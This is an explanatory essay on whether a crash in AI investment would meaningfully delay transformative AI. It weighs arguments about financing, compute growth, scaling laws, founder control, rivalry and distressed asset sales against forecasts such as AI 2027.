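# Whether an AI investment bubble would meaningfully delay transformative AI

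## What a burst bubble and a delay would mean

Fast-growing spending on computer chips, datacenters, data and researchers has helped AI advance since the late 2010s. Much of the money comes from investors and lenders who expect large profits later. If they stopped expecting those profits, the prices of AI-related shares and debt would fall, AI companies might have less to spend, and the most powerful forms of AI might arrive later. Some people think a crash could delay them by many years. Others expect a small delay, because the largest technology companies earn enough from their older businesses to keep building. Still others would treat a crash mainly as evidence of how good the technology is.

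By mid-2026, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet) were spending four times as much on datacenters, chips and other long-lived assets as in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### Transformative AI and timelines

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that hoped to prepare for such AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effect on the world, while two related terms describe its ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most or all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The ideas overlap,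 but an AGI that never left one company's laboratory might change little for some time.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that people associated it with the "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

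An AI timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. Muehlhauser reported a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would exist by 2036, which is one point on such a distribution. Two people could agree on that figure and still disagree by decades about the most likely date. A delay shifts the whole distribution toward later dates.

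The definition leaves some room over what "arrive" means, and how much a burst bubble would delay transformative AI depends on the meaning chosen. Muehlhauser pointed out that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed, though most of them had yet to occur. One can therefore date transformative AI from when systems exist that make the change nearly certain, or from when the change shows up in how people live and work. The earlier date depends mostly on research, while the later one also depends on adoption, which has its own delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical systems that match human diagnosticians in studies and then often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and physician training. A crash would have little effect on regulators' schedules,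 but a recession might make hospitals slower to buy these systems. The delay to the later date would therefore include any slowdown in adoption as well as any slowdown in research.

### Falling prices and falling spending

An AI bubble is a state in which AI assets cost more than their future profits can justify. Finance gives this an exact form. The fair price of a share is the sum of the cash that its owner can expect, with each year's amount reduced to allow for the wait:

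price = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the expected cash in the first year, C₂ in the second and so on, and r is the yearly return investors demand. In a bubble, no plausible series of C's adds up to the market price.

Psychology drives prices up in a bubble as much as arithmetic does. A page from Duke University on the economic risks of AI lists the economist Hyman Minsky's five phases of a typical bubble: a new innovation, a boom, euphoria, profit-taking by early investors, and panic. In *AI Bubble Update*, Jared Bernstein finds a historically wide gap between what hyperscalers and AI developers spend and the revenue they can expect. A bubble can form even if the technology is useful. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman calls AI remarkable and accepts that it may yield big economic payoffs, but he doubts that the companies now building it will capture enough of them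 to cover their costs.

A crash is a large and lasting fall in the prices of AI-related shares and debt, whatever the cause. It can happen without a bubble. For example, if a company will pay out $100 in ten years and investors demand a return of 4% a year, that payment is worth about $68 today. If interest rates rise and investors demand 6%, it is worth about $56, a drop of 17% without any news about AI. Prices can also fall because expectations change. If a company will be worth $100 billion if AI is an ordinary success and $1,000 billion if AI transforms the economy, a 10% chance of transformation makes its fair price $190 billion. If that chance falls to 5%, the fair price falls to $145 billion, almost a quarter less, though both prices were reasonable when investors paid them.

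The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguished two senses of "bubble" in October 2025. In the weaker sense, prices will at some point drop substantially, for instance with the Nasdaq share index falling by 20% and staying down for six months. Mowshowitz put the probability of this at about 25% within the next few years, including falls in which AI shares followed the rest of the market down, as has happened several times in the past half-century. In the stronger sense, which applied in 2000, no plausible forecast of future cash could support the valuations, and Mowshowitz did not think this was true of AI. The distinction affects how long a delay might last. Investors may come back within a year or two of a milder fall, because the profits they hoped for are still plausible, but there is less reason to expect the money to return after a fall like the dot-com crash, because the old prices were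 a mistake. In November 2026 the Nasdaq was 18% below its peak by Bernstein's figures, so even the weaker definition had not been met.

An investment fall is an actual cut in spending on chips, datacenters, data and researchers. A crash may or may not lead to one. When an investor sells a share, the buyer pays the seller, so the company's cash doesn't change. In early 2026 investors grew more impatient for the hyperscalers' spending to pay off. Within weeks Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had together lost nearly $1.5 trillion in market value, as Fortune (2026) reported that February. Yet in June Epoch AI found that hyperscaler spending still matched the group's earlier projection. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than half its market value during 2022, before the fourfold rise in hyperscaler spending.

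These examples show only that the connection can fail. Both falls hit companies with large incomes from other sources or, in Nvidia's case, a supplier to such companies. A developer that has to sell new shares or borrow every year to pay its bills is in a different position. The same disappointment that lowers share prices can also reduce spending. Bengio and colleagues warn that if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to bring in revenue, companies may sharply reduce them.

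### How money becomes capability

A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter once put the case for a delay in compressed form. AI progress comes from exponential growth in computing power and in the quality of methods. That growth comes from exponential growth in investment and in the number of people in the field. A burst bubble would break the growth in investment and so slow AI. Spelled out, the argument is a chain with four links:

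1. Share and debt prices. When they fall, a company raises less money for each share it sells and pays more interest on what it borrows.
2. Spending. The company, or another company from which it rents its computers, orders fewer chips, postpones datacenters or stops hiring.
3. Compute and other research inputs. Developers have less computing power, data and skilled labor than they would have had.
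4. Capability. New models improve more slowly.

Todd agreed with the last step, that a significant and lasting decline in compute investment would slow AI a lot for as long as it lasted, but doubted the earlier ones. Hyperscalers' revenues depend little on the business cycle, so their shares could crash while their investment held up, though Todd added that this had seemed more plausible before borrowing paid for so much of the construction. Past investment has also already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so cuts made today might not slow that growth for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have drawn investors back. The reader changed their mind on hearing this.

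The chain also depends on more than one company's finances. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a smaller company that borrows to build datacenters and rents out the chips. A developer could therefore lose compute because lenders stopped funding the company it rents from, even if its own investors kept funding it.

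"Compute" means computing power, and much of the later argument depends on what developers use it for. Training compute produces a model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist gives a simplified account of the process: build a large computer, use it to train a model to predict a very large body of data, then apply further techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities. Inference compute runs the finished model for its users. It also affects how capable the model is, because a model does better on hard problems when it can spend more computation on intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and R&D.

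Experimental compute, the least visible kind, is used to test research ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' total spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs took about 10% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and training unreleased models. The exact shares are unreliable because the sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but final runs took the smaller share at all three companies. This suggests that a developer short of money could protect its next big training run by cutting experiments. The damage would appear later, as slower progress in algorithms that achieve the same capability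 with less compute.

Compute is the largest research input but not the only one. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to research compute and $2.7 billion to inference. The remaining 30% or so went to staff and other expenses.

The main evidence that capability depends on compute is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Bengio and colleagues explain that when developers increase training compute tenfold, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount across many kinds of task, and that this has held while models grew a millionfold in size. OpenAI tracks the same progress using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results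 in mathematics. Scores fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and compute investments.

Scaling laws imply that steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If each equal step in performance takes ten times the compute of the last, that growth allows a step every 17 months. At twofold growth, each step would take 40 months. Progress could slow even if spending only stopped growing, because developers would then have to rely on cheaper chips and better methods for any further gains.

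The laws are observed patterns that may break down beyond the range researchers have tested, and they concern technical scores more than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the laws predicted. The fact that compute and AI performance rose together also doesn't prove that compute caused the improvement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that compute and "time horizon" both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizon, a measure by the research organization METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. But the number of researchers, the funding and the quality of methods grew over the same years, and any two steady exponentials will look proportional. The paper therefore relies on a model of how compute contributes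 to better methods, which has some experimental support, though the paper calls it limited.

### Delay, news and what counts as meaningful

Causal delay is how much later transformative AI arrives because of a crash than it would have without one. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so any estimate of the delay depends on a model or a judgment. An evidential update, by contrast, is a change in someone's forecast because the crash reveals something about the technology or its market.

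Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2034 and, after a crash, moves the date to 2037. If a rise in interest rates set off the crash, nearly all of the three-year shift is delay caused by the crash. If the crash began because customers found the newest models no better than the old ones, much of the shift may instead correct a forecast that was already too optimistic. Some crashes should prompt little correction of this kind. If investors sell because they discover that competition will erode profits, as Krugman worries, they have learned little about how fast the models are improving.

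A "meaningful" causal delay could be one of months, a few years or a decade, and simple arithmetic can produce a delay of each length. Suppose progress continues at its old pace for two years after a crash, because of the lag Todd describes, and then runs at half that pace until investment recovers.

| Time to transformative AI at the old pace | Length of the half-speed period | Causal delay |
|---|---|---|
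| 1.5 years | any | none |
| 5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 5 years | no recovery | 3 years |
| 12 years | no recovery | 10 years |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on when one expected transformative AI before the crash. A long delay requires that transformative AI was still many years away and that the slump lasts for most of that time.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate one of the longer delays. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, they find that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued. They modeled a gradual slowdown, not a crash, and their model assumes that AI cannot achieve runaway progress by improving its own software without more hardware.

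Many people now expect transformative AI much sooner. A METR investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out its own further development, less than a year away. On that view, a crash that took two years to affect the laboratories would come too late to matter. If a crash somehow delayed progress by six months right away, that would be a large gain for anyone who wants more time to make the technology safe. For a forecaster who expects transformative AI around 2060, a six-month delay would be much smaller than the forecast's margin of error.

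Part of the disagreement is about how long a delay people have in mind. In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, the economist Tyler Cowen answered "Not much" to the question of what could stop or significantly slow AI. He granted that one or more of the major AI companies might go bankrupt and that the exact speed of advance would vary with economic conditions. A person could accept all of that and still expect a crash to delay transformative AI by a year or two.

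## The case that a crash would cause a long delay

In October 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that a fall in AI share prices would probably slow progress only slightly. In the discussion that followed, one reader asked how the effect of a crisis could be "modest". The reader argued that developers rely on raising huge sums to build datacenters and to pay people who are smarter than current models to produce training data by hand, and that a crisis would make those sums much harder to raise. Someone answering the Effective Altruism Forum question *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* wrote that after a complete burst "there might be no more free money", and that training new models would then run into an economic bottleneck even if AGI were otherwise imminent.

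### Progress that needs growing investment

The reader of Todd's newsletter who attributed AI progress to exponential growth in investment thought this made AI unusually vulnerable to a loss of funding. The reader expected an AI bust to slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, and contrasted AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it. Extra money would not have produced better phones much sooner, so losing outside funding would not have delayed them much either.

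AI developers can use nearly all the money they can get. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If OpenAI spent $50 billion again in 2027, its spending would have stopped growing, though few people would call that a collapse.

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people at all tasks by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, with spending growing about 2.4-fold and each dollar buying about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of just under two. In the model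 of Whitfill and colleagues, where growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, progress would eventually slow to a little over a quarter of its old pace.

It would take some time to slow that much, because a company keeps using the chips it already has. But the chips don't last long. Dean assumes about four years of use. Suppose a company has doubled its chip purchases every year, each chip lasts four years, and new chips are no better than old ones. The table shows how its total stock of chips would change if purchases stopped growing or fell by half.

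| Year after the change | Stock if purchases stay flat | Stock if purchases halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +47% | +20% |
| 2 | +27% | +11% |
| 3 | +14% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | −20% |

The stock was doubling every year before the change. It stops growing in the fourth year if purchases stay flat, and shrinks if they are halved. Orders already placed would delay these effects, which is what Todd meant by growth that is already "baked in".

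The newsletter reader had also feared a feedback loop, in which lower investment leads to weaker models, which then discourage further investment, but later thought it less likely because of this lag. The loop could still happen if investors stay away until after the pipeline of new datacenters runs out.

The longest estimate of the delay comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that growing funding can sustain the current pace of scaling only until about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After that, it would take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If AI had not reached the crucial thresholds by about 2030, the wait could last decades.

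This argument applies even without a crash. Investment reaches a limit because no company can keep multiplying its spending without the revenue to match, and a crash would only make that happen sooner. The argument does depend on current methods falling short of transformative AI. The author suspected that training models to reason mostly draws out abilities they already had, but that view is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

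Another estimate implies a much shorter delay. A comment under the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* starts from an optimistic projection that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those deployed when the comment was written. The commenter thought a bubble might cut that by up to a factor of three. If the projected growth takes five or six years, a cut of that size would mean a delay of roughly one year. The estimates differ mainly because the longer one assumes that the commercial success never comes, while the shorter one assumes that compute still grows about a hundredfold.

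### Investors who retreat together

The reader who questioned Mowshowitz also argued that, after a crisis, investors might hold back more money than the economics justified, because each would worry about what others expect of a responsible investor.

After a crash, fund managers could turn down AI projects worth funding because refusing is safer for their careers. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of returning four times the money invested and a 60% chance of returning nothing. On average it returns 1.6 times the money, so a large fund with many such bets should want it. But if the project fails, clients will ask why the manager bought into AI just after everyone had watched it crash. If the manager turns the project down and it succeeds, few clients will complain, since nearly every other fund turned it down too. Each refusal also makes the next one look more sensible, and projects that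 would have paid off go without funding.

The same incentive helps inflate a boom, because managers who stay out look foolish. If herding brought in much of the money now invested in AI, it could also cause more of that money to leave.

Some investors are less exposed to this pressure than others. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, distinguishes backers who are aiming for AGI from those who rely on conventional financial models. By conventional measures, the returns look poor. The investor Harris Kupperman estimated in August 2025 that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade, more than ten times its level at the time, to break even on that year's capital expenditure. He later doubled the figure because datacenters go out of date quickly. Investors who take such numbers seriously may leave after even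 a small scare.

Whether a company keeps spending also depends on who controls it. Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg the formal decision, though even he must pay some attention to the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on whether investors and lenders remain willing to fund them. Many of the industry's debts are also linked. Transformer cites reports that Oracle's cloud deal with OpenAI would require $100 billion of extra borrowing over four years, almost doubling Oracle's debt. If one company failed, lenders would have a reason to lend less to the companies linked to it.

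The article also allows that a company with enough money and conviction could speed up its own research by buying compute for cents on the dollar after a crash. But the article concludes that a crash that drove away the larger pool of conventional investors would probably delay AGI overall, though it doesn't estimate by how much. Herding can explain why funding might fall further than it should, but it gives little reason to expect funding to stay low for long. Investors who left because everyone else was leaving may come back when the first few start making money again, so a delay of many years would require something else to keep them out.

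### Pressure to make money

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, suggests that a crash could also slow research if companies kept much of their compute but used it for something else. The post was partly a reply to *AI 2027*, which, according to the post, had OpenAI's valuation roughly quadrupling to $1 trillion within a year. It also had datacenter investment reaching half a trillion dollars a year, about a tenth of all US private investment, while the leading company's revenue was only $26 billion.

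The author thought that investors were betting on a much more ordinary future, in which AI is about as transformative as the search engine. The first piece of evidence was Nvidia's valuation, then $2.5 trillion, which made sense only if AI kept up demand for Nvidia's chips without learning to design chips itself. The author thought AGI would make the company worthless. The second was that investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promises to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. The author supposed that all three had a similar chance of building superintelligence, so the large gaps must reflect something else, most plausibly their chances of becoming the next Alphabet or Meta. OpenAI had by far the best-known product.

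The low price of Safe Superintelligence supports this reading. The author guessed that superintelligence would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. Even at $10 trillion, a price of $32 billion implies a chance of only about one in 300 that the company would build it and keep the profits. However, investors may have mainly doubted that the company would keep the profits, since a government might take over the technology or rivals might copy it. The price therefore doesn't show how likely they thought superintelligence was.

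If investors are paying for the next Alphabet, they will want profits like Alphabet's. The author argued that in a recession or a falling market, investors would stop tolerating losses and force the companies to put talent and computers into products that sell. The companies could try to replace Google search, perhaps with advertising, or they could sell businesses tools for work such as customer service, which would require hiring sales staff and putting a lot of time and effort into integration. An AI that could do AI research would be a poor investment then, since it pays off only if it leads to AGI. Revenue might eventually pay for the datacenters needed to reach AGI, but much more slowly than venture capital would.

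The post expected this change within 12 to 18 months, so by October 2026 at the latest. Much of its picture of the finances has turned out wrong:

- **Compute spending.** The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is more than the $40 billion that Dean had projected for the leading company.
- **Revenue.** In December 2025 *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the team that wrote the scenario, put frontier AI company revenue at about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate it would pass $26 billion within three months.
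- **Pace.** The same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

Investors also now value OpenAI and Anthropic far more highly than they did in April 2025. The money came, at least until the sell-off of autumn 2026, though the author had doubted it would.

Revenue growth weakens the post's argument most. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, though the forecasters expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold. Even fivefold growth would outpace the growth in compute spending that Dean projected. A company growing that fast would not have to slow down much if it had to rely on its own revenue, provided its customers kept buying during a slump.

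The author also drew too sharp a line between products and research. A reader of the Transformer article who added up the main sources of AI revenue in 2025 included Cursor, a coding tool, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers pay for better coding, and AI developers also need it to automate their own research, so a company under pressure to make a profit could keep improving it.

The argument is still somewhat persuasive where the two goals conflict. One reply to the post pointed out that the main way to raise profits quickly would be to slash research spending, much of which goes on compute. Fundamental research with no planned product would be an obvious target, and a company that made such cuts might look healthier to investors while its progress slowed.

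### Whether timeline forecasts allow for a crash

Transformer also claims that almost no forecast of AGI allows for a slowdown in investment. If so, the forecasts are too early on average. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a crash that would delay transformative AI by four years. A forecast that leaves out this possibility puts the average arrival date a year too early, even if everything else in it is right.

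In *AI 2027*, AI investment keeps growing, and the stock market rises 30% in 2026. Dean projects that worldwide spending on AI datacenters will grow from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In these projections, money never limits growth, but the supply of chips does, especially the supply of memory and of advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. The leading company's revenue reaches $45 billion in 2026, already more than it spends on compute.

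The scenario came with a separate model of when AI would automate coding, and the forecasters who worked on it expected somewhat later dates than the story. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, their median dates for a superhuman coder (an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply) were 2028, 2030 and 2033. A later date leaves more time for a crash to happen first, so omitting crashes matters more for a median of 2033 than for a story that ends in 2027.

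The team's later model comes closer to allowing for a crash. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists investment, along with chip production, recruitment and energy, among the limits that could soon slow the growth of compute and labor. Lower projections for both moved its estimate of full coding automation back by about one year, out of a total shift of three to five years. The AI Futures Project, which produced both forecasts, explained on its blog that growth in compute and staff slows over time in the model. The model therefore includes a gradual slowdown in investment, mostly in later years, whereas a crash would cut growth early, when the model projects it to be fastest.

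The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. Some of them had assumed there would be none. In 2026 they narrowed their forecasts to what happens if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". They give government intervention as an example of what this excludes, but a shortage of money after a crash is not a technical obstacle either. The dates therefore need an allowance for a crash if they are read as predictions of what will actually happen. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the forecasters' median dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, so a one-year allowance would not be unusually large compared with their other revisions.

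Transformer is right that forecasters seldom build a crash into their dates, though some have considered the risk. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, expects growth in the world's AI compute to fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown to supply-chain bottlenecks, mainly in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects investment and compute to keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why they might not.

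Forecasting platforms ought to do better, because their users gain or lose depending on what happens, including any crash. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a combined estimate from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. That estimate may include some allowance for a crash, but nobody can tell how much. Measuring it would require two forecasts, one that assumes a crash and one that assumes none. Even then, the gap between the two dates would overstate or understate the delay caused by the crash itself, because forecasters told to assume a crash would also take into account what might have caused it.

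## The case that the delay would be small

Mowshowitz thought that most large falls in AI share prices would slow progress only slightly. He made an exception for falls with a good reason behind them, such as lower expectations of what models will be able to do, stiffer competition for the profits or a weak economy. But he expected most falls to have no such reason, and said he would probably buy more shares if one came.

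Todd had reached much the same view in *AI stocks could crash* (2024), where he predicted a "modest lengthening" of timelines, for instance because start-ups without revenue would fail to raise money and close. He also wrote that a 50% fall in AI share prices could push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years, which sounds less modest. But that figure covers everything a crash might change in his forecast, including what he learned from it about the technology, so the delay the crash would cause may be only part of it.

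Neither view requires most AI companies to survive. A handful of developers build the most capable models, and if two or three of them kept working at close to their old pace, hundreds of start-ups could close without delaying transformative AI much. The two views differ on what would keep those few developers working after investors had lost confidence in them.

### Paying from profits

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. Todd expected this steady income to keep them building after a crash.

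Forecasters who are pessimistic about AI's finances can still accept this argument. The research firm Gartner calculates that AI datacenters would need to bring in $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover construction, financing and a 12% return, but projects that they will bring in only $3.6 trillion. Yet Kulp reports in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* that Gartner thinks the hyperscalers could survive the shortfall because their income is varied. Gartner expects the neoclouds, which have little other income, to suffer badly.

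Lenders may see it the same way. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI datacenters, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Extend Slide*. He added that his own company, SpaceX, had just raised $40 billion for chips. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* points out that he gave no lending figures and that the $40 billion was a binding commitment whose pricing the parties had not settled. It was still a very large commitment to make while neoclouds were struggling to borrow.

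The argument holds only if the other income survives the crash, and that income may be less steady than Todd supposed. Meta's revenue, which comes mostly from advertising, fell for the third quarter in a row at the end of 2022, partly because of economic uncertainty and partly because of competition (CNN, 2023).

The companies must also want to spend the money on AI. A forum post, *The biggest bet in history*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic might risk their existence to own the future, but that the hyperscalers would refuse to take the losses. The post makes a partial exception for Google, which could probably absorb the losses. If that is right, profits protect Google's own research much better than they protect developers that rent computing power from other companies.

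The sums have also grown large, even for these companies. Five technology giants plan to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In June, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the companies had begun by using cash on hand but were relying increasingly on financial markets. Alphabet, for example, was selling $80 billion of shares in a year when it planned to spend up to $190 billion. Morgan Stanley estimated that Big Tech would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028, and that the companies' own cash would cover only half (cited in Michigan Public, 2025).

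If the other half disappeared, the companies would still buy an enormous number of chips. But in the earlier example of a company that halves its purchases, the stock of chips stops growing in the third year. Profits can prevent a collapse in spending much more easily than keep spending growing, and the longest estimates of delay require only that the growth stop.

### Founders who control the votes

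Shareholders may want a company to pay out its cash even when it has the money to keep building, but at some companies they don't have the votes to force it to. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but controls about 60.6% of the votes because most of his shares carry extra votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Elon Musk holds 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

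Zuckerberg has been strengthening this position. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could sell to pay for AI without weakening his control. Meta said it might raise hundreds of billions of dollars this way over several years. On the same day it raised the low end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. Mint's *Meta share price* reported that Meta's shares fell 7.5% the next day. At most public companies shareholders would have had to approve the new class, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to decide alone.

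The main evidence against relying on founder control also comes from Meta. During 2022 the company lost more than $600 billion in market value while it spent heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual world. That October, according to Fortune (2022), the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20% and to cut capital expenditure, then about $30 billion a year, by at least $5 billion. Zuckerberg could have ignored the letter, but in November he announced 11,000 job cuts, which Silicon UK's *Meta Pleases Investors With ‘Year Of Efficiency’ Pledge* describes as a reaction to investors' concern. In February 2023 Meta lowered its forecast for capital expenditure and promised to buy back another $40 billion of shares. The share price rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading.

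So Zuckerberg, a founder with a majority of the votes, gave way to pressure within months. But Meta's revenue was also falling, and he might have made some of the cuts anyway. The restraint didn't last, and Meta now forecasts spending more than four times as much in 2026 as it did in 2022. The episode fits a delay of about a year better than a delay of a decade.

Voting control also doesn't guarantee that investors will buy new shares. If Meta's share price halved, the company would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and Zuckerberg would own a smaller part of whatever AI eventually earned. Directors and shareholders can also resist. Three directors negotiating with Zuckerberg over the non-voting share plan discussed resigning, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017 after shareholders sued, and Dina (2026)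 reports in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that they have sued again. But these disputes are about control and pay. The board would probably put up less resistance to a founder who wanted to keep building datacenters.

Musk holds a larger share of the votes at SpaceX than Zuckerberg does at Meta, but SpaceX's profits are less dependable. The company lost $4.9 billion in 2025. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* reported that SpaceX's first quarterly profit came in autumn 2026, when its AI unit brought in $7.6 billion, mostly by renting computing power to Anthropic, Google and others. If a crash left other developers short of money, SpaceX could lose some of that income. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes.

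### Rivals who fear falling behind

Managers may keep spending because they think stopping is riskier. In The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, Changwon Chung of the Japanese bank Nomura says a company that falls behind in AI puts even its core business at risk. Chung calls the race "a game of chicken which nobody can quit", and Nomura sees a 75% chance that it continues. During the sell-off of autumn 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signaled that they would keep spending on datacenters and chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*.

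This kind of spending can make sense even if AI itself never earns a profit. Suppose a company's older businesses are worth $2 trillion, and its managers believe that falling behind would carry a 20% chance of losing half of that. Avoiding that risk is worth $200 billion to them, so they would keep spending even if shareholders who look only at AI revenue called it a waste.

If every company halved its spending at the same time, none would fall behind, and the danger from cutting might drop to 5%. The same managers would then pay only $50 billion to avoid it. Rivalry explains well why no company wants to be the first to cut back, but it is a weaker reason to expect spending to hold up in a crash, because a crash frightens every board at once and gives them all the same excuse to cut.

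The argument also assumes that companies lose a lot by falling behind. If a company could copy a rival's model a year later for a small part of the cost, it might do better to wait. In search, at least, falling behind seems dangerous. Alphabet's search advertising weakened in the third quarter of 2026, and investors worried that this was partly because AI-assisted search is better at avoiding ads. That gives Alphabet a strong reason to keep competing in AI, but it also means that AI may reduce the profits that were supposed to fund it.

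### Buying from companies that fail

Some AI companies might gain from a crash. According to the Transformer article that raised the prospect of computing power selling for cents on the dollar, the dot-com bust left many skilled developers looking for work, at lower salaries than during the boom. After an AI crash, a company with cash could hire developers who had lost their jobs and buy what its weaker rivals had built.

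*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) describes how debt could force neoclouds to restructure. They borrow against their chips, which lose value faster than the companies repay the loans, so when they need to refinance, the chips are worth less than the debt. Firms with good credit and their own power supplies would then buy what is left at a discount. Gartner thinks that by 2030 about 80% of neoclouds may have closed or sold themselves to another company. A Gartner analyst told Kulp that when one fails, "the assets don't go away". Someone buys them, probably at a new price.

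However, a sale only moves chips from one owner to another, so it can speed up the buyer's research only by concentrating computing power in fewer hands. Epoch AI finds that frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, so there is room for this. Suppose a lab has 10% of the total, and the total has stopped growing. The lab could double its share three times, to 80%, but not a fourth time. Some of the chips it bought would also be ones that other frontier labs rent from the neoclouds, so those labs would lose some of the computing power it gained.

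Whether the chips would be cheap depends on what caused the crash. If lenders panic while customers still want more computing power than they can get, the neoclouds' shares collapse but their chips stay expensive. Autumn 2026 looked like this, as an executive at the technology firm GDT warned neocloud customers in Kulp's article that replacement capacity was very difficult to find. If customers lose interest instead, chips become cheap, but the buyer has to believe in AI even though its own customers have stopped paying for it.

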